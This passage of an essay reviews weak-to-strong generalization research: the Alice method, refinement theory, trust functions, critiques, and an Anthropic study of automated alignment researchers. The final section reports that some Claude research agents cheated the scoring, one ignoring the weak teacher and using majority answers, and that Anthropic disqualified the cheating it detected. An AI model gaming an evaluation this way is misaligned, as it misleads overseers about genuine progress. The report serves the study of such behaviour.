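The uncertainty statements come from a Qwen model far larger than any student in the experiment, so some of Alice's supervision may not be weak. A model that size can probably solve most GSM8K problems itself. It could help the student without stating the solution, by pointing to the step where the teacher went wrong or by choosing which of several rival answers to mention. The student would then be learning partly from a stronger model, which is ordinary practice and tells us little about superalignment, where no stronger and trustworthy model would be available.

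As a precaution, Wu's team prompted the large model to limit its explanation to the teacher's knowledge of the question. If the large model follows this instruction, it acts as an editor and adds no knowledge of its own.

But nothing enforces the instruction, and the *Sky High* example in the prompt goes a little beyond it. Its sample statement mentions confusion between an actress's voice roles and her on-screen appearances. One of the teacher's responses mentions voice acting, but none shows that confusion, so the diagnosis comes from whoever wrote the example. A large model that follows the example might well add diagnoses of its own, and a good diagnosis is a large part of solving a maths problem.

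A better reply is that Alice still does fairly well without the statements. This is how far it was ahead of the older method, with both using the cascade:

| Dataset | Lead with statements | Lead without statements |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.52 | −0.45 |
| TriviaQA | 6.89 | 5.85 |
| GSM8K | 11.63 | 5.13 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.73 | 5.60 |

On TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge, more than 80% of the lead remains, so the large model can't be responsible for most of it. On GSM8K, more than half of the lead disappears, and on HotpotQA all of it does. The drop on GSM8K could mean that knowing the teacher's uncertainty is especially useful in maths, or that the large model was adding hints. Having the small teacher write its own statements would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the reported variants does this.

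The reply also weakens the case Wu's team can make for Alice. Any improvement that remains without the statements can't come from the large model, but it can't come from the teacher's stated uncertainty either, which was the main thing Alice added to what the teacher passes on. The student then sees only a weaker model's answer before writing its own, and without the no-teacher control, we can't tell whether seeing that answer helped.

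## What later research says about the idea

*Alice* may never have been formally published. Its second version is marked "Preprint. Under review". Shujin Wu's work has appeared at COLM, a conference on language models, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Shujin Wu* page, which doesn't name any papers. The research below tests related methods, not Alice itself, but much of it bears on Alice's central idea, that a student should rework a weak teacher's answers before learning from them. Researchers call this refinement.

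### Why refinement can work

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect refinement to beat simple training. The paper predates Alice, which doesn't cite it. It treats a language model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas. The strong student can already produce the concept its trainers want, but not reliably. The weak teacher uses the right concept but makes mistakes.

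In their example, the trainers want a model that talks like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the teacher, Falcon-7B, answers in a pirate's voice but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A student trained on such answers picks up both the voice and the mistakes. To refine the answers, the team puts several of the teacher's questions and answers into the student's prompt, then asks a new question. GPT-3.5 copies the voice from the examples and names the right actor. The student then trains on these new answers.

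The team proved its results for a simplified model in which each concept is a linear function. If the teacher is biased, the average squared error after simple training is at least

(1 / (1 + η))² × B₁ + (η / (1 + η))² × B₂

where B₁ is the teacher's squared bias, B₂ is the untrained student's, and η measures how strongly training holds the student near its starting point. (The full bound has a third term, which is never negative.) When η is 0, the student inherits the teacher's bias, and when η is very large, it keeps its own. If both biases were 1 and η was 1, the two terms would add up to 0.5. A compromise can therefore help, but extra training data can't bring the error down to zero.

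For refinement, the error is at most roughly

A / n + B × e^(−mρ)

where n is the number of refined answers, m is the number of teacher examples in the prompt, and ρ is lower for weaker teachers. Both terms can shrink towards zero, though a weak teacher has to supply more examples.

The proof makes two generous assumptions, that the student is already capable of the right concept and that the teacher's mistakes never resemble a different concept. There is some evidence for the first in ordinary weak-to-strong training. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of language models saved at different stages of their initial training. Students began to beat their teachers only after enough of that training. The second assumption is harder to accept because it excludes some of the systematic mistakes that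 make weak supervision dangerous.

In the pirate experiment, GPT-4o scored each trained model's accuracy and style out of 10. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini with Llama-2-7B as its teacher:

| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval accuracy | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.08 | 6.71 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
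| Substitute for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.58 | 2.42 |

Refinement was the only method that did reasonably well on both. (The team couldn't change how OpenAI trains its models, so its substitute for the confidence loss was to train on the teacher's answer and the student's own answer to each question.)

Results in maths were more mixed. Refinement improved GPT-3.5's maths, while simple training often made it worse. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either. Somerstep and colleagues could see this because they also tested the untrained students, which Wu's team did not report doing. They argue that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if the student does better than it did before training.

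### What refinement leaves behind

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), reaches a less optimistic conclusion. It uses a more general version of the model, in which the teacher can be biased in ways the student doesn't account for. A student that reads the teacher's answers in effect infers which concept they came from. If it picks the right concept 90% of the time, about a tenth of its refined answers will come from the wrong one, however many questions it works through.

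This conflicts with the earlier proof less than it may seem to. In that proof, the second term shrinks only as the prompt gets longer, so some error remains at any fixed length.

The follow-up also covers a version of refinement in which the student corrects one teacher answer at a time, the part of the theory most similar to Alice. This works well if a teacher with the wrong concept would have given a very different answer, but badly if the teacher's bias makes the right concept hard to recognise. Neither analysis includes anything like Alice's uncertainty statements, which might help the student guess correctly.

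The team also describes a procedure that does reach zero error in theory, given enough data. It sorts the strong student's own responses into groups, finds the group most like the teacher's answers and trains the student on that group. The teacher's answers are used only to choose the group, so its mistakes never enter the training data. In a small test, this taught GPT-4o-mini a persona without reducing its accuracy. Refinement also preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. Responses are fairly easy to sort by persona, but the team warns that the procedure may not be practical for tasks such as maths, where right and wrong solutions can look much the same.

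### Asking whether the student already knows

In Alice, the student decides for each question whether to rely on its teacher. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to make that decision. The student first answers questions from other datasets with known correct answers, and learns to predict which ones it will get right. On the new task, it trains on its own answer if the predicted chance of being right is above 80%, and on the teacher's answer otherwise.

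Before using a teacher's label, the method adjusts it slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

new label = 0.9 × teacher's label + 0.1 × weighted average of similar questions' labels

If the teacher puts the probability of "yes" at 0.6 and the average for similar questions is 0.9, the new label is 0.63.

With a 1.8B Qwen teacher and a 14B Qwen student, the method reached a PGR of 0.71 on science questions, 0.41 on reading comprehension and 0.45 on commonsense reasoning, compared with 0.45, 0.18 and 0.21 for simple training. Removing the classifier brought the commonsense PGR back to 0.21, so the classifier seems to account for the whole gain on those questions. The advantage over other improved methods was sometimes tiny. On reading comprehension, the method was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best of them. With the much weaker GPT-2 as teacher, its PGR on reading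 comprehension was only 0.15.

Accuracy on the science questions stayed between 89.8% and 90.7% whichever of three datasets Lang and colleagues used to train the classifier. But people knew the answers in all three datasets. For superalignment, the classifier would have to work on questions that no human can answer, where a confidently wrong student would train on its own mistakes.

### Asking whether the teacher is right

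*Trust Functions* instead checks the teacher with a small network, which uses the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. After training on one labelled dataset, the network can be used on a different dataset in the same format. On multiple-choice questions, about 98% of the answers it selected from the Qwen teacher were correct.

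The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the students. The first two rows are averages over five multiple-choice datasets, and the last row is accuracy on AIME, a school maths competition.

| Student and teacher | Teacher | Untrained student | Unfiltered teacher answers | Trusted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 13B, taught by 1B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
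| Qwen3 14B, taught by 0.6B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, taught by 1.7B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

Filtering made a big difference for the OLMo2 student but very little for the Qwen student on AIME. The Qwen student had already gained 7.1 points from unfiltered answers.

The first row also shows a problem with PGR. The team measures recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 12% for unfiltered answers and 96% for trusted ones. PGR measures it from the teacher's score, which gives 0.83 and 0.99. The student would have a PGR of 0.81 before learning anything from its teacher. A high PGR for a capable student therefore proves little unless researchers also report the student's score before training.

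The team tried a chain of teachers on chess puzzles, much like Alice's cascade. With filtering, the 14B student solved 48.2% of the puzzles after a chain, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. Without filtering, the chain raised the score only from 38.1% to 39.1%. This supports the Alice team's view that a cascade needs good supervision at each stage.

Students trained on the same number of puzzles with correct solutions scored only 40.0%, so the filtered students beat their supposed ceiling, as Alice's students had. The choice of puzzles explains most of the difference. When the team kept the puzzles the filter had chosen for direct teaching but replaced the teacher's moves with the dataset's correct ones, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves.

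### Criticising instead of demonstrating

Commenting on an answer is often easier than producing one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student answers first, the weak model criticises the answer, and the student revises it. Wu's team had wanted the teacher to respond to the student's work in a similar way, but dropped its two-turn version.

Critiques from a 1.7B Qwen model that solved only 40% of 60 AIME problems raised an 8B model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, critiques from a small Phi-4 model raised a larger one's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. The gain on hard science questions was only 1.5 points.

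The team didn't test a student that revised without a critique, so some of this gain may come from having a second try. On IFEval, the student succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 77.8% of tasks when working alone and on 90.8% with critiques. It still reached 88.0% when the team deliberately picked critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, for tasks where such critiques could be found. On the science questions, however, these critiques removed the whole gain, so the content of the critiques mattered there.

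Jin and colleagues then trained the student to give, without critiques, the answers it would have given with them. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, which is a serious limitation because it is meant for overseers who can't check the answers themselves.

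*Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation*, a 2025 workshop paper, also has the teacher evaluate the student's work. The researchers found this more robust to unreliable feedback than either simple training or refinement.

A weak model's input can also make a strong model worse. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Allspark*, had two models take turns writing a single chain of thought, with the student giving the final answer. An untrained 1.7B partner lowered a 4B student's maths score from 96.9% to 93.0% and its reasoning score from 81.2% to 79.7%. After the team trained the partner to help a copy of itself reach correct answers, the student scored 96.1% in maths and 82.8% in reasoning. The scores differ by only a few questions out of 128, but they make Alice's lack of a no-teacher control look more important.

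### When the questions change

Alice's teacher and student train on two halves of the same dataset, but human overseers may have to supervise a new system on questions unlike any they have practised on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that simple weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its teachers in such cases. Their method, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It beat other methods by over 30% on unfamiliar data and gave more weight to the more accurate teachers. It can't help an overseer who has only one source of supervision, or whose sources all make the same mistake.

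The filter in *Trust Functions* has a related weakness. It worked on new datasets in a familiar format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### Claude's attempt at the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a PGR of 0.97 on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. OpenAI's simple training had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this kind of task. The teacher was a 0.5B Qwen model and the student a 4B one. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel as research agents, then took five more days to find the method that reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

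The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They never saw the correct answers, but scores based on those answers guided their search, and nobody overseeing a superhuman system would have such scores. Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. The best method also worked on new data, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, so its success didn't depend only on the quirks of one dataset. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made coding worse.

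Another of the agents' methods, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, is a form of refinement. It prompts the untrained student several times, with different wording, to choose between replies. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and combines the teacher's and student's choices into a corrected label. The student trains on these labels, and the method uses the improved student to correct them again. This procedure reached a PGR of 0.78.

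Anthropic tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its normal training system. (The company's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical post reports higher scores for others.) The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they had the model choose A or B without letting it reason first. Alice's students reason before they answer, but nobody seems to have tried that at this scale.
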